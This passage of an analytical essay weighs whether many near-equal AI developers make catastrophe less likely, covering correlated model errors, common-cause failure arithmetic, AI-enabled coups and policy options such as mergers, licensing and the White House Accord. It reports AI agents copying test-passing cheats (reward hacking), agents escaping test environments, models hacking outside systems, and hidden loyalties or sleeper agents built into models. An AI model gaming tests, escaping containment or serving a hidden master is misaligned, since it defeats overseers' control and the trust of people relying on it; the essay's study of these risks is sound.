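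Larger models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

A legal test gives a more hopeful result for the diversity argument. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models still shared many errors. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. One dissenting system may be enough to raise an alarm when the majority is wrong. But someone then has to work out that the dissenter is right, which the president's experts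 could not do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' responses. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

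That evidence is weaker than it looks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of response pairs with different ideas still passed the original study's main threshold for similarity, because they answered the same request. Some effect remains, since the original study's pairs passed two to three times as often. In the new tests, about 80% of responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. People might do much the same, but the original study had no human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

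### What wrong answers say about dangerous failures

These results are a good reason not to multiply different companies' failure probabilities together as if they were independent, but they don't measure how likely several systems are to cause a disaster at once. A multiple-choice test mostly measures what a model knows, whereas a loss of control depends on what a system tries to do when it has the opportunity. A misunderstanding of Colombian law shared by fifteen models doesn't make a loss of control more likely. Two models could also disagree on every test and still share a rare flaw that no test covers.

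More direct tests of safety, such as FAR.AI's jailbreaks and the simulated race game, have found large differences between developers' models. This is encouraging, but those tests mostly compared how often systems fail, and systems that share a flaw can still fail at very different rates, as the two programs with the same geometry mistake did.

The incidents of 2026 may be better evidence than any benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same kind of failure: agents at both companies got out of test environments that their developers had thought secure. But the failures didn't disable every developer's systems at once. If a shared weakness causes a survivable accident at one company months before it causes trouble at another, the other developers get a warning. The danger is a shared flaw that stays hidden until systems are strong enough to do irreversible harm.

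### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families from different makers tended to err in the same direction about writing systems, and attributed this to shared web text. A false claim, or material planted to mislead AI, could therefore reach several systems.

Companies also use similar methods to turn a model trained on text into a useful assistant. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this stage contributes to the trend. Changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. If the standard method rewards a system for appearing to behave well rather than for behaving well, every company that uses it could end up with the same hidden problem.

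Some models learn from other models' outputs, either because a developer trains on them deliberately or because those outputs have spread across the web. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies also start from the same base models and measure their progress with the same tests. It concludes that different company names are weak evidence of independence. A flaw that the usual tests don't detect can survive at every company that relies on those tests.

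Developers also share infrastructure. They buy many of their chips from the same suppliers, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and build on much of the same open-source software. This doesn't give their models the same beliefs or goals, but one software flaw could let an attacker into several laboratories, as the PHP flaws exposed websites that had nothing else in common. A failure at a cloud company could also shut down several defenders when people needed them.

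Some of the similarity between AI systems comes from practices that reduce risk in other ways. Gan's model suggests that laboratories would race less if they published all their capability findings immediately, and Amodei wants companies to copy one another's safety techniques. Both would make the industry's methods more uniform. Copying a good safeguard is usually still worthwhile, because a company without one is easier to attack than a company that uses the same one as everybody else. But if all companies depend on that safeguard, anyone who defeats it at one company can defeat it at the others.

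### Failures that spread between systems

Systems that start out different can also pick up bad behaviour from each other when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents, using five OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

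When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

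To test how far the cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. This time, none of the code was labelled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

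The team and network results come from copies of a single OpenAI model, so they show how cheating spreads within one developer's system, not between companies. Comparisons between models give the diversity argument some support. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat. A mixed team would at least have contained some members that objected. However, Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's models may not always be the resistant ones.

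Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that unwanted behaviour spread among OpenAI's agents through their unsanctioned message board. It is unclear how much the board influenced the agents, because they were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Whether AI systems from different developers fail independently depends on whether they read each other's work. If they share code repositories, websites and message boards, a failure that began in one company's agents could spread to another's, even if the two companies trained their models completely differently.

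### A common cause in numbers

A small example can show what likeness does to each argument. Suppose that each of n systems has a 5% chance of failing, as in the earlier repeated-risk example. With probability g, a common cause makes all of them fail at once. Otherwise they fail independently, each with probability q. To keep each system's total chance at p = 5%, q has to be

q = (p − g)/(1 − g).

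The chance that at least one system fails is then

g + (1 − g)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ],

and the chance that all of them fail is

g + (1 − g)qⁿ.

Suppose also that other developers can contain 90% of separate failures, but that nobody can contain a common one because it has taken out the defenders' systems too. Replacing q with q/10 in the formula for at least one failure gives the chance of catastrophe. With five developers, the results are:

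| Chance of a common cause (g) | At least one system fails | All five fail | Catastrophe, if others contain 90% of separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 19.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2.5% | 14.4% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 4% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 5% (the systems always fail together) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Similarity between systems weakens the case against having many developers. If no failure can be contained, the risk is the chance that at least one system fails, which falls from 22.6% to 5% as the systems become more alike. A sixth developer adds 3.9 percentage points to that chance if failures are independent, 2.2 points if g is 2.5%, and 0.9 points if g is 4%.

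With good containment, five independent developers are safer than a single uncontained one, but that advantage shrinks as their systems become more alike and g rises, and it disappears when the systems always fail together.

A little similarity between systems weakens the claim that some working system will always be left much more than it weakens the claim that more developers mean more accidents. A 1% chance of a common cause barely changes the chance that at least one system fails, but it raises the chance that all five fail from about one in three million to one in a hundred. The risk that every system fails also can't fall below g, however many defenders there are and however good they are at stopping separate failures.

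Nobody has measured g for dangerous failures, and it probably differs between causes. If a company's system fails because the company skipped a test or left a security gap, its rivals probably won't have the same failure and may well be able to help. A failure caused by a training method whose results nobody fully understands is more likely to affect everyone who uses that method. In that case, a fallback that doesn't depend on near-frontier AI, such as older and simpler models or people who can physically switch off the computers, may add more protection than another competitor with a similar system.

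## Do several near-equal developers stop any one of them from seizing power?

An AI system that never malfunctions can still help cause a catastrophe if it obeys someone who wants to seize power. The diversity argument is usually thought strongest for this risk. Others only need to stay strong enough to resist, rather than prevent every accident or stop every criminal. They also have good reason to resist, since anyone who takes over a country takes over its AI companies too.

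But having several near-equal developers protects people much better from a power grab by a company's boss than from one by a head of state, and only while the developers stay near-equal.

### How a few people could take control

People who seize power normally need help. Soldiers have to follow their orders, officials have to run the country afterwards, and any of them can refuse. A small force can be enough when the rest of the army doesn't resist. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

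In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite these cases and argue that advanced AI could remove the need for supporters. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and similar skills.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. This could begin without a plot. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robots as tensions rise with a rival power. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict.

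Hidden loyalties are a more likely route to power for the boss of an AI company. He could have a system trained to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. Today that would take many people's work, and one of them might object. Once AI does most AI research, he could tell one generation of systems to build the same loyalty into the next. Eventually an army could buy robots that those systems had designed to be loyal to him. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 such deception was still easy to detect.

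A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to hack into a country's military robots, build weapons in secret, or plan a political takeover with better advice than anyone else has. The group could do this even if its AI had no official role in the army or government.

Each route is harder when other people hold comparable systems, but each also has a gap that more developers would not close.

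| Route | How comparable systems help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing human staff | An army can buy from several companies, so none of them supplies all its robots | All the robots may still obey one commander |
| Hidden loyalties | Auditors have AI good enough to look for them, and one company's systems can monitor another's | Several suppliers may build on the same company's model and inherit its loyalty |
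| Exclusive access | Others can notice the plan, fix the flaws it depends on and oppose it | A chief executive may have stronger AI than his own staff, his board or the public |

The number of suppliers an army needs to prevent any one of them from staging a coup depends on how much force a coup takes. If n companies each supply an equal share of the army's robots, and a coup takes a share t of them, no single company can stage one as long as n is greater than 1/t. Four suppliers are enough if a coup takes 30% of the robots, but the army needs more than twenty if a coup takes only 5%. The share needed should be higher if the other robots would fight back instead of standing aside as Dahomey's army did.

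More suppliers also mean more chances that one of them is disloyal, as with accidents. But one disloyal supplier out of five would control only a fifth of the robots, and the other four-fifths could contain it.­

Forethought considers the risk of one developer seizing power much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. It expected the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, AI speeds up its own development and governments take more control. So far the number has not fallen. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the difficult science benchmark used in Forethought's report, and the same three companies held the top places on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026.

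### When the customer is the danger

Ten developers offer little protection against a head of state seizing power if all ten sell him systems that follow his orders. Having more developers can even remove a safeguard, because a customer refused by one company can ask another.

According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. A contract dispute is far less serious than a coup, but this one shows that one company's refusal may achieve little when a near-equal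 competitor is available.

If each company would refuse an unlawful order with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all n refuse is

rⁿ.

When r is 80%, a government that depends on one company is refused 80% of the time. If it can choose from five companies, all five refuse only 33% of the time. So a group of developers that is a strong defence against one of its own members can still be a weak defence against its most powerful customer, which needs only one company to comply.

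A common rule would help more here than extra companies would. Forethought proposes several safeguards that don't depend on how many companies make military robots. One is a rule that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would have to pass through several human officers or be approved by several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

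### What a short lead is worth when AI speeds up

The leading companies' released models are currently weeks or months apart. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies how fast AI might advance, argues that the gap in capability may widen even if the gap in time stays the same. She thinks that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead could soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. People might then have to rely on that company's AI, such as Claude, for protection against the same AI.

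Suppose that the useful work a company gets from its computers doubles every d months. A company with a lead of L months then gets

2^(L/d)

times as much work from the same number of computers as its rival.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-month lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
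| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 4 times | 64 times |

If the doubling time is a year, a company three months ahead has a 20% advantage, which a rival could offset by buying more computers. If the doubling time is one month, the same three-month lead is an eightfold advantage. The rival still reaches the leader's present position in three months, but the leader gets much further in that time.

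Nobody knows how fast the doubling might become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 40% chance that AI research done entirely by AI would fit at least three years of progress, at recent rates, into four months or less, and about a 10% chance that it would fit at least ten years into that time. These estimates come from a model with three uncertain inputs, and slower progress is more likely than not under them. But if three years of progress did fit into four months, AI would advance nine times as fast as it does now, and a three-week lead would equal about six months of progress at today's pace.

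In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, the leader succeeds in seizing power if it can prepare an attack in less time than the lag plus the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. The lag is how long after the leader the rival reaches the dangerous level of capability. If the attack takes six months to prepare, the defence takes three and the lag is one month, the rival is ready after four months, in time to defend itself. If AI makes both kinds of preparation nine times as fast, the attack takes about three weeks and the defence about ten days. The lag is still a month, because it depends on when each company started, so the leader finishes preparing its attack before the rival reaches the dangerous level.

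This assumes that AI can speed up the whole attack, but factories may be harder to speed up than research. If building weapons takes five of the six months and can't be sped up, the attack still takes more than five months, and the rival is safe even if its defence takes the full three months. A leader could avoid that delay by hacking robots an army already has. An army that automates quickly may therefore give rivals less time to save it.

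A lead can also shrink if rivals hire the leader's staff, copy its published methods or steal its model, or if a careful leader slows down. Forethought notes that a leader could widen its lead by using its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them.

### The models that companies keep to themselves

Developers may also be less equal than their public scores suggest, because those scores leave out unreleased models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. It described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

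By November the reported gap was much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some results from such models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

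When both companies have strong private models, one may have pulled away from the other, and public scores can't rule that out. Suppose company A's released model is one month ahead of company B's. If A's best internal model is six months ahead of its released one and B's is only two months ahead of its own, A's real lead is five months. If those numbers are reversed, B leads by three months, and outsiders comparing the released models would get the order wrong.

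Staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. This might reduce misuse, but it would do less about loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It could also raise the risk of a power seizure, because it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A company could end up with that access for good safety reasons, even if nobody there wanted power.

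Even if companies are perfectly equal, power inside each one can be concentrated in a few people. If only the chief executive and a few colleagues at each of five companies could use the best AI without restrictions, five small groups would be watching one another. Employees are a check on those groups today because the companies need them, but they lose much of that influence once AI can do their work.

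### Cotra's two remedies

One response would be to keep several companies level on purpose. Cotra doubts that anybody could manage this precisely, and points out that a tighter race leaves less room for the work of keeping AI under control. She is more interested in two rules:

1. A company must offer for sale, to anyone, every model that it uses internally.
2. A company must train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

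The sales rule would deal directly with hidden leads. Rivals, journalists, courts and armies could all use the leader's best model, and outsiders could test it. But the model's owner would still have more power than its customers. A company that can run a million copies has a large advantage over a customer who can afford a thousand, and it keeps the weights and the knowledge of how to build the next model.

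The rule also conflicts with the way Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, because Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview internally while offering it only to selected organisations. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it, which might prevent accidents like OpenAI's in July. But a less careful company could comply by selling the model to everyone, including criminals.

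Forethought would give different groups access to different AI abilities. The public would get strategy and persuasion where possible. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, and several government bodies would oversee military ones. A model too dangerous for general sale would still be available to many of the company's employees, independent auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. For hacking and biology, this seems better than Cotra's version because it prevents a monopoly without giving every attacker a copy. But somebody has to choose the trusted users, and a government could favour its friends. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives already wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about access.

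Training AI to obey the law would be most useful against an executive who gives plainly illegal orders. It would help less when the law is unclear, for example when a president and a court disagree about who has authority. A clever plotter might also find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Secretly building loyalty into a model might not be illegal, so Forethought wants a separate rule against it. One reader replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to take partial or full control of the companies, in which case the people who decide what AI obeys may also be those most able to change the law.

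Both of Cotra's rules need an outsider to check that companies follow them. That inspector would need to see the company's internal models, training data and records, and would probably need AI nearly as capable as the company's own. Near-equal rivals can supply that AI. With a single developer, the inspector might have to use that developer's own model to search for hidden loyalties. This is one of Forethought's main reasons for advising against merging AI projects unless other risks require it.

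### Deterrence by sabotage

Near-equality between countries can make an attack less or more likely. A government that can match a rival's AI has less to fear from it, but one that expects to fall permanently behind may attack while it still can.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will give any country a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader would have to reduce its enemies' retaliation to a level it could bear, which is very hard when they have nuclear weapons. But a rival may attack because it believes the leader will gain such an advantage, even if that belief is wrong.

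Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 12.5%. Even if an attack were certain to stop American progress, it would make sense only if the resulting war were less than an eighth as bad for the rival as losing its independence. Near-equality between developers lowers the chance that the United States gets the advantage. Convincing promises of restraint lower the chance that it would use the advantage this way, and cutting that chance to 20% would bring the combined chance down to 5%.

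Such promises are hard to believe. A government could promise restraint in bad faith and break its word once it had the advantage, or it could mean the promise and later change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more practical when rivals are uncertain, since the United States then only has to keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will use force to stop it. They could launch cyberattacks on its AI data centres, or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies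 it needs for training. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to develop superintelligence first.

The threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) protects countries far behind the leader as well as near-equals, because a country doesn't need the second-best AI to damage a power station. But when the race is close, MAIM also makes sabotage attractive as a way to take the lead. Delaying the leader by three months would move a country that is one month behind into first place, but would do little for a country two years behind.

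The main objection is that governments may not know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that tracking a rival's progress reliably is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a project that was no threat. The reports about unreleased models strengthen this objection. Satellites can see the huge data centres that training runs need, but an improvement in method may leave no visible sign, and progress in methods would speed up most if AI took over AI research.

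In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the temptation to sabotage will exist whatever anyone thinks of MAIM, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn it into deterrence. This is a good answer to people who hope that governments will ignore each other's progress, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation. A frightened government with poor information is still likely to act, but it is more likely to act too late or against the wrong target.

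### Waltz, Sagan and the bomb

Political scientists have debated a similar question about nuclear weapons for over forty years. In 1981, Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread "may be better" for peace. A war between nuclear powers could destroy both, so their leaders would avoid fighting over anything less than survival. He thought even a small arsenal would make a country safe, because no attacker could be sure of destroying every bomb before the country retaliated.

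Scott Sagan replied that armed forces, not perfectly rational leaders, manage nuclear weapons. Armed forces follow fixed routines, hide their mistakes and pursue their own interests. They may favour attacking a rival early or fail to protect their weapons, and complex systems produce accidents that nobody foresaw. Every new nuclear power therefore adds another organisation that can fail in these ways.

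The record gives each of them some support. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil region in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. That counts against the strongest version of Waltz's claim, but both sides kept the war limited.

Sagan found alarming failures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. That incident fits both theories, since an organisation failed and a nuclear-armed neighbour was cautious.

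The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for Waltz than it may seem. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding it for the 81 years since 1945. The record is hard to reconcile with a constant annual risk much above 4%, but it doesn't show whether the world has been very safe or moderately lucky.

Waltz and Sagan were also largely worried about different events. Waltz's argument concerns deliberate attacks, while Sagan's strongest evidence concerns accidents. Both arguments could hold for AI, because having more developers could make it harder for one to dominate the rest while adding places where someone loses control of a system.

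A balance among AI developers differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways, most of which make it look less stable. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require near-equal arsenals. China deterred the United States and the Soviet Union for decades with a far smaller arsenal, because a few surviving bombs can do unacceptable damage however many the other side has. A company with the second-best AI has no obvious equivalent to those bombs. It can resist only if its system is good enough to defend against the best one, and if AI capabilities double fast enough, being a month behind could leave it unable to do so.

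Nuclear deterrence also works partly because governments can recognize a nuclear attack when it happens, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI progress has no equally clear red line, and a company may cross whatever line exists during an ordinary week of research.

Nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage, whereas companies run their AI systems all day and connect them to other people's computers, so Sagan's kind of accident has many more opportunities to occur with AI. The most tempting time to attack a country is before it has a usable weapon, which is when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. AI developers may stay in that dangerous stage for years because each new model could make the others obsolete, whereas nuclear rivals eventually reached a fairly settled balance.

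Waltz's argument may still hold for countries facing a foreign AI leader, because their existing nuclear weapons will continue to deter attacks unless AI makes it possible to disable them. But people whose own government or largest AI company turns against them can't threaten nuclear retaliation. They depend on courts, soldiers and engineers who can refuse to cooperate, and on other developers whose systems are capable enough to help them.

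## Is it safer to have fewer developers or a common minimum standard?

Someone worried about the least careful developer can try to reduce the number of developers, or instead make all of them meet a minimum standard. Someone who mainly fears a seizure of power will dislike having fewer developers, and may also distrust whoever enforces the standard. Most proposals take one of four approaches.

| Response | Number of frontier developers | The least careful one | Concentration of power |
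|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | One in the West, plus any abroad | As careful as the project's managers choose to be | Highest |
| A few licensed developers | Perhaps three to five, plus any abroad | A regulator can shut it down if it is at home | High, shared between the companies and the regulator |
| Many developers under a common rule | About the same as now | Has to meet the standard, if someone enforces it | Lower, though the enforcer gains power |
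| Wide open release | Few train models, but anyone can run and alter them | Anyone with enough hardware | Lowest, though the owners of the most computers keep an advantage |

### Merging the Western projects

The fullest analysis of a merger is still Forethought's 2024 research note on a single Western AGI project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They ask how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and the risk of theft.

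A merger would end the race between Western companies, but this may improve safety less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could slow separate companies by regulating them. Separate companies also have reasons to inspect each other's systems and to publish safety work that makes them look responsible, and a merger would remove those reasons.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling the West's computing power should lengthen its lead, and a longer lead would let the merged project slow down later, when AI is between human-level and superintelligent and safety work is most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold the West back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. And politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would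 find it hard to pause when the race was nearly over.

Merging Western developers into one project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the skill and the motive to expose the project's wrongdoing. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best model, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or barring it from political lobbying. But competing companies must sell good products to survive, whereas a merged project would do so only because of a policy that officials could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that explained what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

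A merged project would leave thieves fewer security systems to breach, and the government would do more to help protect them. The project would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start earlier, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive.

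They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but that a merger is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

Critics such as Scher reply that this underrates the danger of AI taking over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they list this among the ways they could be wrong. They had not modelled the trade-off, but a rough version is simple. Let T be the chance of a takeover with several projects, r the fraction of it that a merger would remove, and D the extra chance of a power seizure that the merger would create. If both outcomes are equally bad, a merger helps when

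rT > D.

Suppose a merger removes 30% of the existing takeover risk, T, and adds five percentage points of power-seizure risk. The merger is then worth doing only if T is above about 17%. It would remove 2.4 points of takeover risk if T were 8% and 15 points if T were 50%, while adding five points of power-seizure risk in either case.

So the answer could depend on the estimate of takeover risk, but only if r is positive. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that r is large, because they expect a merger to intensify the race with China. If a merger raised takeover risk by a tenth, a pessimist who started at 50% would end at 55%, and would have more reason than an optimist to oppose the merger. The critics therefore have to show that a merged project would be more careful or go more slowly, not just that takeover is likely.

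High training costs push towards few projects, but not necessarily towards one. Some people support a merger because they think rising costs will lead to one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson disagree that this is inevitable, because if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the sales and both cover their costs.

### One base model, many products

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would train them further for particular uses and compete to sell them.

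This would put the most expensive step where inspectors could watch it closely, and customers would still have a choice. But some of the danger would remain elsewhere, because developers now get much of an AI agent's ability, and some of its unwanted behavior, from the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. If twenty companies each did that stage themselves, it could still go wrong at any of them.

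Controlling pretraining may also do little to control the speed of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project models a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continues. In this model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

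The arrangement would also create a common cause of failure, because every product would inherit any hidden flaw or secret loyalty in the base model. The central project would have to either hand the weights to companies, which would give thieves many places to steal them from, or run the models on its own computers, which would let it cut off a company it disliked.

A milder measure would leave the companies separate and limit how far ahead any of them could get. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, buyers are never more than about a year behind. If it grows a hundredfold a year, they are at most six months behind. The maximum lag therefore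 shrinks as progress speeds up, though six months could by then be a very large gap in ability. Selling weights to known companies also carries less risk of misuse than releasing them to anyone with an internet connection.

### Licences and open weights

A government that licensed only a few developers could exclude the worst ones, who create most of the risk if carelessness varies a lot. In the earlier example of four careful developers and one careless one, removing the careless one cut the risk from 23.2% to 3.9%. Three licensed companies would also be enough for an inspector to use one company's AI to examine another's.

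But whoever grants licences can also take them away. A government that wanted AI to carry out unlawful orders could threaten the licence of any company that refused, and with only three companies, it would have few refusals to overcome. The US Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 shows that officials will pressure a supplier that turns them down. Licensing is safer if courts can quickly review decisions and the law lists the grounds for refusing a licence.

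Wide open release is nearly the opposite choice. It leaves officials without a list of companies to threaten, but a minimum standard can't bind people who have downloaded the weights. Anyone who prefers open release has to rely on containment, which looks fairly promising for software but poor for biology.

Licensing and open release can be combined with a common rule. For example, a law could require every developer to pass the same tests before publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, and exempt weaker models.

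### The White House Accord

The broadest common standard so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name he now prefers for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of checks at any company that trains or deploys frontier models:

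1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These checks cover training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models getting out of test environments. The checks also apply to xAI, whose safeguards against misuse were the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

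But the accord puts no limit on how fast anyone develops AI and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

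On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can evidently overrule an internal team even when it is right. The accord's value probably depends on whether the auditor and the board committee can stop a project or only object to it.

### Amodei's five principles

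In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower growth in AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei's November essay turns this into an outline for American legislation with five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
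- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, and they would check whether its safety practices work as it describes them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After developing a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
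- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block models that reach certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

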